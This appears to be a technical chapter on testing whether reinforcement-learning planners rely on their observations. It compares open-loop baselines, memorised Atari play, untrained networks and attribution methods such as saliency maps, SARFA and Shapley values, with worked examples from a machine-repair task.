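| Best fixed sequence of actions | Good timing is enough, without any observations |
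| Policy that sees only the clock, trained like the planner | The training algorithm could have done as well with a schedule |
| Untrained network | The network's structure and starting numbers are enough, without training |
| The planner itself, fed shuffled observations | The planner would earn as much if its observations did not match its situation |

The random policy in the first row is a common choice and often the easiest to beat. Suppose the machine in the repair example were worn in only 10% of periods. A policy that decided by a fair coin flip would earn 0.5 per period. One that repaired at random in 10% of periods, as often as Rule would, would earn 0.82, and one that never repaired would earn 0.9. A planner that earned 0.85 would therefore do much better than the fair coin but worse than never repairing.

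Which simple policy does best depends on the task. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a collection of Atari games for testing learning programs and reported scores for three simple policies: a random one, the best constant action, and Perturb, which repeats one action 95% of the time and otherwise acts at random. In Asterix, the constant action scored 650 and the random policy 288. In Seaquest, Perturb came first with 451. In H.E.R.O., the random policy scored 712 and the constant action scored 0. A human beginner scored 620 in Asterix and 156 in Seaquest, less than the best of these policies in each game. The learning programs of the time beat all three policies in 40 of 55 games. In some of the others, including Tennis, doing nothing was the best policy because a player who doesn't play loses no points.

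The best fixed sequence of actions has an expected return at least as high as that of any policy that receives only the time step. Such a policy is equivalent to choosing a fixed sequence at random, so its expected return is an average over sequences and cannot exceed that of the best one. In most tasks, researchers cannot find the best sequence directly, so they often train a policy that receives only the time step and use it instead.

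Feeding the planner shuffled observations tests the planner itself. As with the shuffle tests on a log, the result depends on whether the analyst shuffles single records or swaps whole episodes. In the independent world, either method lowers Rule's return from 1 per period to 0.5. In the alternating world, only shuffling single records lowers it, because swapping whole episodes leaves the calendar intact.

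### The value of feedback

The *value of feedback* for a planner is its return minus the best open-loop return:

V(π) = J(π) − max J(a₁, …, a_T),

where J is the expected return and the maximum is over all fixed sequences of T actions. In a deterministic environment, feedback cannot be worth more than zero. DTU Compute's *Lecture 2 handout* (2025), from a university course on control, gives the reason: the starting state and the earlier actions already determine the current state, so there is no advantage in waiting to observe it.

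In the independent world, nobody can predict wear, and no list of actions earns more than 0.5 per period on average. Feedback therefore adds 0.5 per period for Rule, which earns 1.0, and 0.3 for Noisy rule, which earns 0.8. It adds nothing for the other four planners.

In the alternating world, the list "repair, leave, repair, leave", Schedule and Rule all earn 1.0. The value of feedback for Rule is therefore zero, although Rule reads the wear sensor in every period and would act differently if the reading changed. The value is −0.2 for Noisy rule, because its occasional coin tosses make it earn less than the list, and −0.5 for Constant, Coin and Arbitrary.

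A positive value of feedback proves that a planner uses its observations, since no policy without them could earn as much. A value of zero doesn't show whether the planner uses them. Nor does a good return by itself, because a fixed schedule of actions might earn the same.

### The Brute and other memorised games

For several years, researchers tested learning programs on Atari games that a program could win by repeating memorized joystick movements. Each game in the original collection always started in the same state, and the same movements always had the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) measured how much a program called the Brute could gain from this predictability.

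The Brute stores every history of play it has tried as a path in a tree. It works backwards from the rewards to find the value of each branch, follows the best path found so far, and occasionally takes a random action in case there is a better one. In a deterministic game, one visit to a branch is enough to learn its exact reward. The Brute's histories include the screens as well as the actions, but in such a game the actions determine the screens, so it is in effect searching for a good list of actions.

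Machado and colleagues compared it with two programs that learn to respond to the screen: DQN, which uses a neural network, and Sarsa(λ), an older method that uses image features designed by hand. They then repeated the comparison with *sticky actions*. At every time step, with probability 0.25, the game repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the program's new one. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of play, first in the deterministic games and then with sticky actions.

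| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute won two of the five comparisons, including Asterix. In an earlier test under different rules, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. With sticky actions, its score fell by at least 60% in every game, while the other two programs lost at most a fifth of theirs. The deterministic scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

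A memorised sequence can still work under milder noise. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) tested a program called JERK on levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. JERK doesn't use the screen. It tries sequences of button presses, keeps a running average of the reward from each, and replays the best ones more and more often. The game delayed a quarter of JERK's actions by one frame, about a sixtieth of a second. JERK scored 1,904, compared with 1,489 for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that does use the screen. Another such algorithm, Rainbow, scored 2,749, and human players averaged 7,438.

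The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular test for teams of agents, has a similar weakness. It has 14 battle maps, and a separate agent controls each unit of an army. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that saw only the time step and the ID of the unit they controlled. These policies won as often as policies with full observations on several maps, and failed to learn anything good on only four. The armies and their starting positions never varied on a given map, so the agents could largely repeat one sequence of moves. When Ellis and colleagues randomised both, policies that saw only the time step and unit ID failed on every map, including those where policies with observations did well.

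Random starts worked in StarCraft but do not stop the Brute. Machado and colleagues note that programs of its kind still do well when only the starting state varies, because everything after the start remains deterministic. The Brute can probably handle varied starts because its histories include the screen, which lets it recognise a start and replay the sequence it memorised for that start. A clock-only policy cannot tell one start from another. A trained planner could also observe only the start of an episode and then follow a fixed list of actions. It would beat any single open-loop sequence and have a positive value of feedback, but it would not react to anything that happened later.

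### Walking without sensors

Walking seems to need feedback, since a robot that starts to fall has to notice. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, found that simulated robots can walk fairly well without it. They moved each joint i along a wave,

q_i(t) = a_i sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i,

where a_i is the size of the movement, φ_i its timing relative to the other joints and b_i its midpoint. The phase θ_i advances at one speed while the leg swings and at another while it supports the body, and all joints share those two speeds. A search program adjusted these numbers, about a dozen in all, using only the total return of each episode. Anyone could write out the resulting joint positions before the robot moved. (A low-level controller then converted the positions into motor torques. Controllers of this type normally measure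 the joint's actual position, so the planning was open-loop but the motors probably were not.)

On five standard simulated tasks, the oscillators performed about as well as PPO. SAC, the strongest learning algorithm in the comparison, beat them on most tasks, so feedback helped on those tasks, at least compared with the best waves the search found.

The researchers then added random noise to the first sensor in each robot's observation, fixed it at zero, or fixed it at five. SAC's performance fell quickly, and the other learning algorithms also did worse. The oscillators were unaffected because they use no sensors, but they did worse when the researchers gave the robots random pushes.

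SAC performed much better under the noise if it had also trained with noise on that sensor. It had learned to ignore the sensor, which evidently was not essential to the task, whereas ordinary SAC had come to depend on it. So if return falls after an input is broken or shuffled, the planner relied on that input, but a planner that had never relied on it might have done just as well.

Raffin and colleagues also tested both methods on a real four-legged robot the size of a cat. SAC's walking speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the real robot. The oscillators' speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36, which was the fastest walk on record for that robot. The researchers attribute SAC's failure to rapid, jerky commands, so the result is better evidence about smooth movement than about whether a robot needs observations.

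A planner without inputs does not have to act at random. The oscillators, for example, receive no observations, but their movements are regular and repeatable, and a search for higher return produced them. If a trained planner ignores its inputs, the analyst still has to find out whether it is most like Schedule, Constant or Coin.

### Observations that help in training but not in use

Some planners need observations to find a good sequence of actions but not to carry it out. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (Terpin and D'Andrea, 2025) demonstrated this in a tabletop water channel. A learning agent controlled how fast a cylinder rotated in the current, and its reward was the increase in drag on the cylinder or, in a separate task, the decrease. Some agents received a detailed real-time map of the flow behind the cylinder, measured with a camera and laser.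 Others received only the drag, the previous command and the motor's speed. Each agent trained for 60 one-minute episodes, and each version of the experiment had ten training runs.

The researchers also recorded the actions of agents that had the flow map and replayed those actions as fixed sequences. For comparison, they ran a grid search over simple sine waves to find good open-loop settings.

| Policy | Increase in drag | Decrease in drag |
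|---|---|---|
| Trained and run with the flow map | 25.5% | 32.4% |
| The same agents' actions, replayed | 23.2% | 32.1% |
| Trained and run without the flow map | 1.8% | 31.4% |
| Selected sine wave | 26.6% | 29.7% |

Using the best open-loop result for each task, the value of feedback is about −1.1 percentage points for increasing drag and 0.3 for decreasing it. On average, the sine wave did slightly better than the trained policies in the first task, and replay did about as well as them in the second. Yet none of the ten runs without the flow map learned to increase drag. Terpin and D'Andrea think this is because drag usually falls before it rises. It fell at first in 96% of the episodes that ended with a sustained increase, so an agent that observes only drag sees it fall after actions that would later have raised it. They add that this pattern doesn't prove the cause.

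The trained policies may well have been responding to the flow in ways that made little difference to average drag, so the matching averages don't prove that they had stopped using the flow map. When the aim was to increase drag, acting with observations had an advantage of about three percentage points over replay across all of training, though this estimate comes from only three training runs. In both tasks, the way drag varied over time also differed more between a live run and its replays than among the replays.

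The conditions also favoured replay, because the researchers let the water settle for a minute before each episode and did not test what happened after a disturbance. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) gives a formal condition for when replay is faithful. Recordings are *open-loop consistent* to within ε if replaying their actions from the same state leads, h steps later, to a distribution of states and actions within ε of the recorded one. The difference is measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the alternating world, Rule's recordings have a distance of 0 and a replay earns the full return. In the independent world, a recording always pairs repair with a worn machine, but a replay does so only by chance. The distance is 0.5, and the return falls from 1 per period to 0.5.

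### What untrained networks do

Comparing a planner with an untrained network tests whether training contributed anything. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (Adamczyk, 2025) showed that a network with random weights usually doesn't act randomly. A typical network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. If each step moves the agent only a short distance, its next observation is much like the last one, so it takes nearly the same action again.

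Adamczyk proved that, in a simple setting with deterministic movement, such an agent is at most ½ δ L_a L_π t² away from the line set by its first action after t steps. Here δ is the length of the longest possible step, L_a limits how strongly the next position depends on the action, and L_π limits how strongly the action depends on the position. In simulations, agents with a fixed untrained network moved along smooth, nearly straight paths, which an observer might reasonably have taken for movement toward a goal. The agents wandered like diffusing particles only when Adamczyk drew new random weights at every step.

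An untrained network can also be designed to ignore its input almost entirely. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of training choices, recommends making the weights in the policy's last layer 100 times smaller at the start. The initial action probabilities are then almost the same for every observation. On a simulated humanoid robot, this change alone improved performance after training by 66%. If training fails, the planner may still ignore its inputs because it started that way. Before concluding that the planner learned to ignore its inputs, an analyst should measure how much the same network depended on them before training.

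A fair comparison of returns needs more than one untrained network. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) generated 10,000 random networks for each of several designs and tested them without training on five classic control tasks. More than 3% of the simplest networks solved CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, so ten such networks have at least a 26% chance of including one that succeeds. On Pendulum, the best of the 10,000 simplest networks scored −812, far below the −140 that counts as a solution. Training may therefore have contributed little to a planner's success on CartPole, but it almost certainly contributed a lot to success on Pendulum.

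The successful CartPole networks respond to their observations. A high return from an untrained network is therefore evidence that the task is easy, but it does not show that the task can be done without observations.

### Finding the best open-loop policy

The value of feedback depends on the best open-loop return, which is hard to find when there are many possible action sequences. An episode of 20 yes-or-no repair decisions has about a million sequences, and a computer can try them all. Atari has 18 joystick actions and 60 frames per second, and Bellemare and colleagues calculated that looking one second ahead would take about 10⁷⁵ simulation steps.

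Practical methods search only part of this space. Eberhard and colleagues start with an arbitrary sequence of actions, run it, and record the states it passes through. Their algorithm then works backwards from the end of the episode to estimate how a small change in each action would alter the return, adjusts every action slightly to increase the return, and repeats. They prove that this process converges under certain conditions, including a fixed starting state and a deterministic environment. However, it may converge to a sequence that is better only than similar sequences, and a very different one might have a much higher return.

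Training a clock-only policy can also fail when the task doesn't require observations. On one StarCraft map, Ellis and colleagues' clock-only policy learned nothing with the MAPPO algorithm but did well with QMIX. Anyone who had tried only MAPPO might have concluded that the map required observations. Similarly, the water-channel agents without the flow map failed to increase drag, even though a simple sine wave could.

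Apart from sampling error, a search can underestimate the best open-loop return but not overestimate it, so the estimated value of feedback tends to be too high. A fixed action sequence that matches the planner's return is good evidence that the task can be done without observations under the conditions tested. If the search finds none, the planner may need its observations, or the search may have been poor.

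Test conditions matter just as much. A deterministic test favours open-loop policies and doesn't show how well a planner reacts to surprises. Newer tests may be more demanding in this respect. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) compared robot policies that observe before every action with policies that carry out several actions between observations. When the task was simply to pick up and move a cube, the difference in performance was much smaller on two older benchmarks, with machine-generated data, than on a newer one.

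Adding noise corrects the bias only if it resembles the noise present when the planner is used. Even then, an average can hide rare but important events. If wear departs from the calendar in 1% of periods, the best schedule earns 0.99 per period and Rule earns 1.0, so feedback adds only 0.01 per period. In a real factory, however, one missed repair could cost more than a hundred routine ones.

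## What attribution scores and attention maps can show

Comparing returns can show that a planner needs its observations, but not which features it responds to. Attribution methods give each feature a score for a particular decision. If the input is an image, analysts usually display the scores as a heat map over the pixels, called a *saliency map*. The methods differ considerably in what they compute, and some can produce a convincing map for a planner that ignores its input.

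### Gradient saliency

The method that needs the least computation uses the gradient, which is the slope of the policy's output as one feature changes. If f(s) is the output for input s, the score of feature i is the size of ∂f/∂s_i. Training software already calculates such slopes, so scoring every feature adds little work.

The result depends on which output the analyst chooses. Suppose a network has learned to follow Rule and calculates the probability of repair as σ(20 × *worn* − 10), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It repairs a worn machine with probability 0.99995 and a sound one with probability 0.00005. When the machine is worn, the slope of this probability is only about 0.0009, because the curve has flattened out near 1. The wear sensor therefore looks negligible, even though it almost completely determines the action. The slope of the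 *logit*, the number inside the brackets, is 20, which makes the sensor look dominant.

For Constant and Coin, both slopes are zero at every input. But a slope near zero at one input is weak evidence that a planner ignores the feature, because a slope measures the effect of tiny changes, and a binary sensor's reading never changes by a tiny amount.

### Perturbation saliency and SARFA

Perturbation methods make a larger change, such as blurring part of an image or removing an object, and compare the output before and after. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) discusses two earlier formulas for measuring the effect of changing state s to s′. Greydanus and colleagues used half the squared distance between the two sets of action probabilities, ½‖π(s) − π(s′)‖². Iyer and colleagues used Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â), where Q is the agent's estimate of the return after an action and â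 is the action it chose.

If the perturbation flips one binary feature, the first formula gives *worn* a score of 1 for Rule and 0.36 for Noisy rule. It gives every feature a score of 0 for Constant and Coin. For Arbitrary, it gives A and B a score of 1 each, so it detects the dependence that comparing averages missed.

Puri and colleagues think both formulas highlight too much. In one of their chess positions, the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so both formulas mark it as important. Removing a certain black pawn doesn't affect the value of the chosen move, but it makes a different bishop move more attractive. This changes the action probabilities, so the pawn looks important too.

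Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), deals with these problems in three steps. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1,

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′),

and calculates Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), the fall in the chosen action's share. Removing the white queen hardly changes this, because all the moves lose value together. The second step leaves out the chosen action, recalculates the shares of the others before and after the change, and measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if the shares are identical. From this it calculates K = 1/(1 + D), which is close to 1 when the other actions keep their relative standing. The score is the harmonic mean of the two numbers,

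S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp),

which is low if either of them is low.

The repair task has only one other action, so that action's share among the remaining actions is always 1. D is therefore 0, and S reduces to 2Δp/(1 + Δp). The second step thus makes a difference only for planners with three or more actions. A feature that does not affect the Q-values scores zero.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players, who attempted 15 puzzles. The players solved 72% with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map, 41% with Greydanus and colleagues' maps and 25% with Iyer and colleagues' maps. (The paper's text describes Iyer and colleagues' maps as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its figures.) SARFA's maps also best matched the pieces that experts had marked as important in 100 puzzles. Both results show that people find the maps useful, but a map could highlight the right pieces without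 reflecting how the program chose its move.

### Attention weights

A network with attention layers produces attention weights whenever it chooses an action, so collecting them takes no extra computation. But a large weight may have little effect on the output, as the examples of image models and elliptic curves showed. The weights also add up to 1, so the largest of four must be at least 0.25 even if the planner ignores its input.

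Suppose an attention layer gives *worn* a weight of 0.97 and the other three features 0.01 each, but attaches the same fixed vector v to every feature. Its output is 0.97v + 0.01v + 0.01v + 0.01v = v for any sensor readings. The planner therefore acts like Constant, even though its attention map highlights only *worn*, the sensor that a maintenance manager would most expect to matter.

### Shapley values

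Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together, but none can do so alone. Each party's Shapley value is one third, because the small party is as useful to a coalition as the large ones.

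For n players in a set F, with v(C) as the payoff to a coalition C, the value of player i is

φ_i = Σ over C ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ].

The first bracket is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of the coalition C arrive before player i. The second is what player i adds by joining C. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average contribution over all possible joining orders.

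Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four conditions. The values must add up to the difference between the full payoff and the payoff with no players. Two players who always contribute the same amount as each other must receive the same value. A player who never contributes must receive zero. If a game's payoff is a weighted sum of the payoffs of two other games, each player's value must be the same weighted sum of their values in those games.

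To explain a planner, the analyst treats its features as the players and defines v(C) as some quantity calculated with only the features in C visible. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three such quantities that earlier researchers had often confused.

| Target | v(C), with only the features in C visible |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Average probability of the action over all states with the same visible values |
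| Outcome | Expected return if the planner uses those average probabilities in this state and its normal policy in all others |
| Prediction | Average estimate of the return over all states with the same visible values |

The targets can give very different results for the same planner. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car follows a road sign and turns right, although turning left would get it to its destination by an equally long route. The sign influences the car's behaviour but not the outcome. In another, an agent plays noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent and must block a line. The opponent's two marks have the highest outcome scores, because the agent might fail to block the line if it couldn't see them. All the prediction scores are zero, because every game ends in a draw, so no square helps to predict the result.

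The same happens with Rule. In the independent world, with a worn machine and only the current period's reward counted, *worn* has behaviour and outcome scores of 0.5. Its prediction score is 0, because Rule earns 1 in every state. An analyst who explained Rule's estimate of its own return could easily conclude that Rule didn't read the wear sensor. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), by Beechey and colleagues, had warned that Shapley values of a value function do not explain an agent's behaviour or performance. The 2025 paper notes that several studies had calculated such values, and that anyone who reads them as explanations of behaviour risks misunderstanding the agent.

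### Scores for the six planners

Suppose A is on and B is off, so Arbitrary repairs. The average probability of repair is 0.5 when neither feature or only one is visible, and 1 when both are. Whichever feature is revealed second adds 0.5, so averaging over the two orders gives A and B a Shapley value of 0.25 each. Shapley values detect the joint dependence because they consider features in combination. But the two scores can't distinguish a pointless mapping from a good rule that needs two sensors.

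To describe a planner as a whole, an analyst has to combine scores from many states, but averaging them does not work. Beechey and colleagues prove that, for any policy, each feature's behaviour scores average to zero over the states the policy visits. For example, *worn* adds 0.5 to the probability of repair when Rule's machine is worn and subtracts 0.5 when it is sound. Averaging the absolute values of the scores prevents them from cancelling.

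Outcome scores need not average to zero. Beechey and colleagues leave open whether their average is informative, but in the repair task it is.

| Planner, independent world | Average size of behaviour scores | Average outcome scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | *worn* 0.5 | *worn* 0.5 |
| Noisy rule | *worn* 0.3 | *worn* 0.3 |
| Schedule | *odd period* 0.5 | all 0 |
| Constant | all 0 | all 0 |
| Coin | all 0 | all 0 |
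| Arbitrary | A 0.25, B 0.25 | all 0 |

Arbitrary's choice is right half the time, so the outcome scores of A and B are positive in half of all periods and negative in the other half. The averages for Rule and Noisy rule equal the value of feedback for each planner.

In the alternating world, the two no longer agree. Rule's outcome scores still add up to 0.5, although the value of feedback is zero. Under Beechey and colleagues' definition, a planner that sees no features acts at random with its own overall action frequencies, so Rule repairs half the time. This baseline is easier to beat than the best fixed sequence of actions.

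### Filling in the hidden features

A trained network needs a value for every feature, so the analyst must choose values for the hidden ones. Two methods are common. The *conditional* method averages over the values that usually occur with the visible ones. The *marginal* method draws the hidden values from their overall distribution, regardless of the visible ones. When the features are independent, both methods give the same scores.

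The conditional and marginal methods give different results in the alternating world. Suppose it is an odd period, the machine is worn and Rule repairs it. Both methods give an average probability of repair of 0.5 with no features visible, and 1 with *worn* visible. They differ when only *odd period* is visible. The conditional method fills in a worn machine, because the machine is always worn in odd periods, so the probability is 1. The marginal method fills in a worn machine half the time, so the probability is 0.5.

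| Method | v(neither) | v(*worn*) | v(*odd period*) | v(both) | Score of *worn* | Score of *odd period* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The score of *worn* is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The conditional method gives ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25, and the marginal method gives ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

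The conditional method therefore gives half the credit to a feature that Rule never reads. It also gives Schedule the same scores, because it uses only situations that occur, and the two planners agree in all of them. The marginal method distinguishes the planners, giving Schedule 0 for *worn* and 0.5 for *odd period*. It can do this because it sometimes gives the planner a worn machine in an even period, which amounts to an intervention.

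Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional method. They argue that a policy's response to an impossible input has no clear meaning, and that a trained network usually makes some use of every feature, so features with a true score of zero are rare. Their arguments are reasonable if the aim is to describe which information is associated with the planner's actions. The marginal method seems better for finding out which sensors a planner reads, and the input combinations it creates are the ones that matter if the machine ever stops following the calendar. A published score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it. SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, uses the marginal method.

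### Bright maps from almost nothing

Gradients, perturbation scores and Shapley values are all zero for Constant and Coin. A real network that effectively ignores its input usually has scores slightly different from zero, and the way an analyst displays them can hide how small they are.

Heat maps often require software to divide each score by the largest, which hides how large the scores were. When the barely trained network with almost even action probabilities repairs with probability 0.501, against an average of 0.5, its Shapley values must add up to 0.001. Suppose they are 0.0006 for *worn*, 0.0003 for *odd period*, 0.0001 for A and 0 for B. Dividing by the largest turns them into 1, 0.5, 0.17 and 0. It also turns Rule's only non-zero score, 0.5 for *worn*, into 1. The wear sensor is then equally bright on both maps, although Rule's score for it is more than 800 times the network's.

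Keeping the scores in their original units prevents this mistake. Behaviour scores are also simple to check, because they must add up to the difference between the action's probability in a given state and its average probability. If that difference is tiny in every state the planner visits, the planner hardly responds to its features there, whatever the map looks like. The check needs the network's own probabilities, so it fails if the evaluator always takes the most probable action.

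### The cost of Shapley values

An exact calculation averages over the possible states for every subset of the features. Thirty features have about a billion subsets. Beechey and colleagues treat a small game of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as close to the limit of exact calculation.

In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) instead train neural networks to estimate the values, using a method called FastSVERL. For behaviour scores, the first network receives a state with some features replaced by a placeholder and learns to predict the probability that the planner assigns to an action in the complete state. Because it has only partial information, its best possible prediction is the average probability, which is v(C). A second network learns to output one score per feature, so that the scores in any subset C add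 up as closely as possible to v(C) − v(∅). A final correction makes the sum exact for the full set of features.

They first tested this on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough for an exact comparison. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for each part of the method they checked, including the outcome scores. A mean squared error just under 0.01 would still mean a typical error of nearly 0.1, which would matter for a score of 0.25. Errors in the first network also made the second less accurate.

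In larger versions of the game, with 24 to 36 features and up to at least 280 billion states, the second network needed between 710,000 and 780,000 training updates, with no clear increase as the game grew. Nobody can calculate the exact scores at that size, so a low training error means only that the second network agrees with the first, which may itself be wrong. In one position that Beechey and Şimşek examined, the empty rows for future guesses had scores close to zero and the most informative recent guesses had high ones. These scores make sense for Mastermind, but they come from only one position.

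A simpler variant omits the first network. Each time it needs v(C), it picks one state with the same visible values and uses the planner's action probability there. These estimates are noisy, but the second network averages out the noise during training. On the small game, the variant halved the total training time and was about as accurate as training with exact values of v(C).

Beechey and Şimşek also trained the explanation alongside an agent that was still learning. The correct scores started close to zero because the untrained agent's outputs did not depend on its features. As the agent improved, the estimated scores became much less accurate if the explanation received only one or two updates for each update of the agent, but stayed fairly accurate with ten or more. An explanation calculated before the planner's latest round of training may therefore describe an outdated policy.

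### Do claims drawn from saliency maps survive a test?

Even when an attribution score is accurate, an explanation of the planner's behaviour based on it can be wrong. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about game-playing agents using saliency maps as evidence. In 40 cases the researchers explained the agent's behaviour, but in only 3 did they offer further experimental evidence. They offered none for the nine claims based on attention maps.

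Atrey and colleagues then tested three such stories on agents that play Atari games. They used a version of the games that let them change the game itself, for example by moving a wall, so that the agent still saw a normal screen. For each story, they made gradient, perturbation and object-based maps.

The first story concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight the area around it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighted area should move with the tunnel. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Reflecting the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not restore the original pattern. The agent may have learned something about tunnels in particular places,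 but not to aim at tunnels wherever they appear.

In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The game is deterministic, so the agent might have been using the score to look up its next move, much as Schedule uses the calendar. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as holding it constant, making it count down or replacing it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward in every case, so it did depend on the score. But the score's saliency hardly changed, even though some changes reduced the reward far more than others. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The saliency map correctly identified a feature that mattered but did not show how the agent used it.

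The third explanation, which a viewer drew from the saliency maps, was that nearby enemies are more salient because the agent has learned to avoid them. The pattern did not hold over 1,000 frames. The correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak and varied in sign, from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

These experiments used one agent design and two games, and Atrey and colleagues chose stories that looked interesting, so the results don't show how often such stories fail. They do support the paper's recommendation to treat a saliency map as a source of hypotheses to test.

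### Randomised weights and the insertion metric

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares the saliency maps that five perturbation methods produce for agents on four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each game.

In their first test, Huber and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made a new map each time. A map that reflects what the agent has learned should change. Most did, but Greydanus and colleagues' maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer affects the choice of action most directly. This happened because their formula adds up changes across all the actions. When Huber and colleagues measured only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the trained weights.

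As Huber and colleagues acknowledge, this test is easy to pass because it only identifies methods that do not work at all. Their second test, the *insertion metric*, is more demanding. It starts with a completely covered screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, beginning with those the map ranks highest. After each step, it measures the agent's output for the action the agent originally chose. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, the output should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve.

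The researchers covered the screen with either black pixels or random noise, and measured either the Q-value or the advantage of the action. The table shows the average areas for the Ms. Pac-Man agent. Occlusion slides a black patch over the screen, and RISE averages the results of many random masks. The last column gives the results for a map of random numbers.

| Cover and output | Occlusion | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
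|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Black, advantage | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Noise, Q-value | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Noise, advantage | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

With a black cover, occlusion was best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage. With noise, both did worse than the random map. Occlusion's Q-value result under noise rose from 0.54 to 2.98 when the sliding patch was grey, but its advantage under the black cover then disappeared. No method did well on every version of the test, and the results varied greatly from state to state. (Huber and colleagues' written formula for SARFA uses D where the original has 1/(1 + D), which would reward the side effects that SARFA is meant to penalise. If their program did the same, its results may not apply to the original method.)

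The insertion metric can also help identify a planner that ignores its input. Constant's output stays the same however many features the analyst uncovers, so its insertion curve is flat for every map, including a random one. The flat curve is more informative than the map, whose brightest spot may be meaningless.

### Four climate planners with different profiles

Attribution scores can also vary widely between planners that do the same job. In the master's thesis *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, Wolf (2022) trained agents to steer a very simple model of the world's climate and economy. The agents observed the excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and the stock of knowledge about renewable energy. Each simulated year they could halve economic growth, make renewables cheaper, do both or do nothing. The aim was to reach a stable future that runs on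 renewable energy.

Wolf used four learning algorithms and calculated SHAP scores for 500 states that each agent had visited. High carbon raised the estimated value of a state for DQN and its refinement DuelDDQN, which choose actions by estimating each action's return, but lowered it for A2C and PPO, which train a separate policy network. Economic output had almost no effect on DQN's estimates but raised DuelDDQN's. Wolf describes the agents' interpretations of the environment as "extremely diverse, despite all reaching the Green fixed point similarly often".

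The claim of similar success needs some qualification. Over all of training, three of the agents reached the goal in about 60% of episodes, while A2C reached it in only 12%. However, slow learning lowers that figure, and the best trained A2C agent succeeded from almost as many starting points as the others.

One explanation is that the task has several good policies, as the alternating world does. A later paper on the same climate model, *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, 2023), supports this explanation. It found that the agents' policies differed significantly with the learning algorithm and the reward function. But from many starting points, the successful policies began with similar actions, usually restraining growth and promoting renewables together.

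The other explanation is that the scores are unstable, or at least vary for reasons unrelated to how the agents act. Most of Wolf's plots explain estimates of a state's value, and two agents can act alike while making different estimates. In Wolf's test, DQN and DuelDDQN ended up in the same final state from every starting point, despite their different profiles. Each agent's scores also came from the states it had visited, so SHAP measured each feature against a different average for each agent.

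Only two of the plots, for the policy networks of A2C and PPO, concern the choice of action. They also differ, with A2C's scores emphasising low economic output and PPO's emphasising high output. This is better evidence of different policies, but Wolf suspects the difference reflects A2C's slow training, during which A2C often failed because the economy had shrunk too far. The scores also measure the strength of whichever action the network preferred, and that action can change between states.

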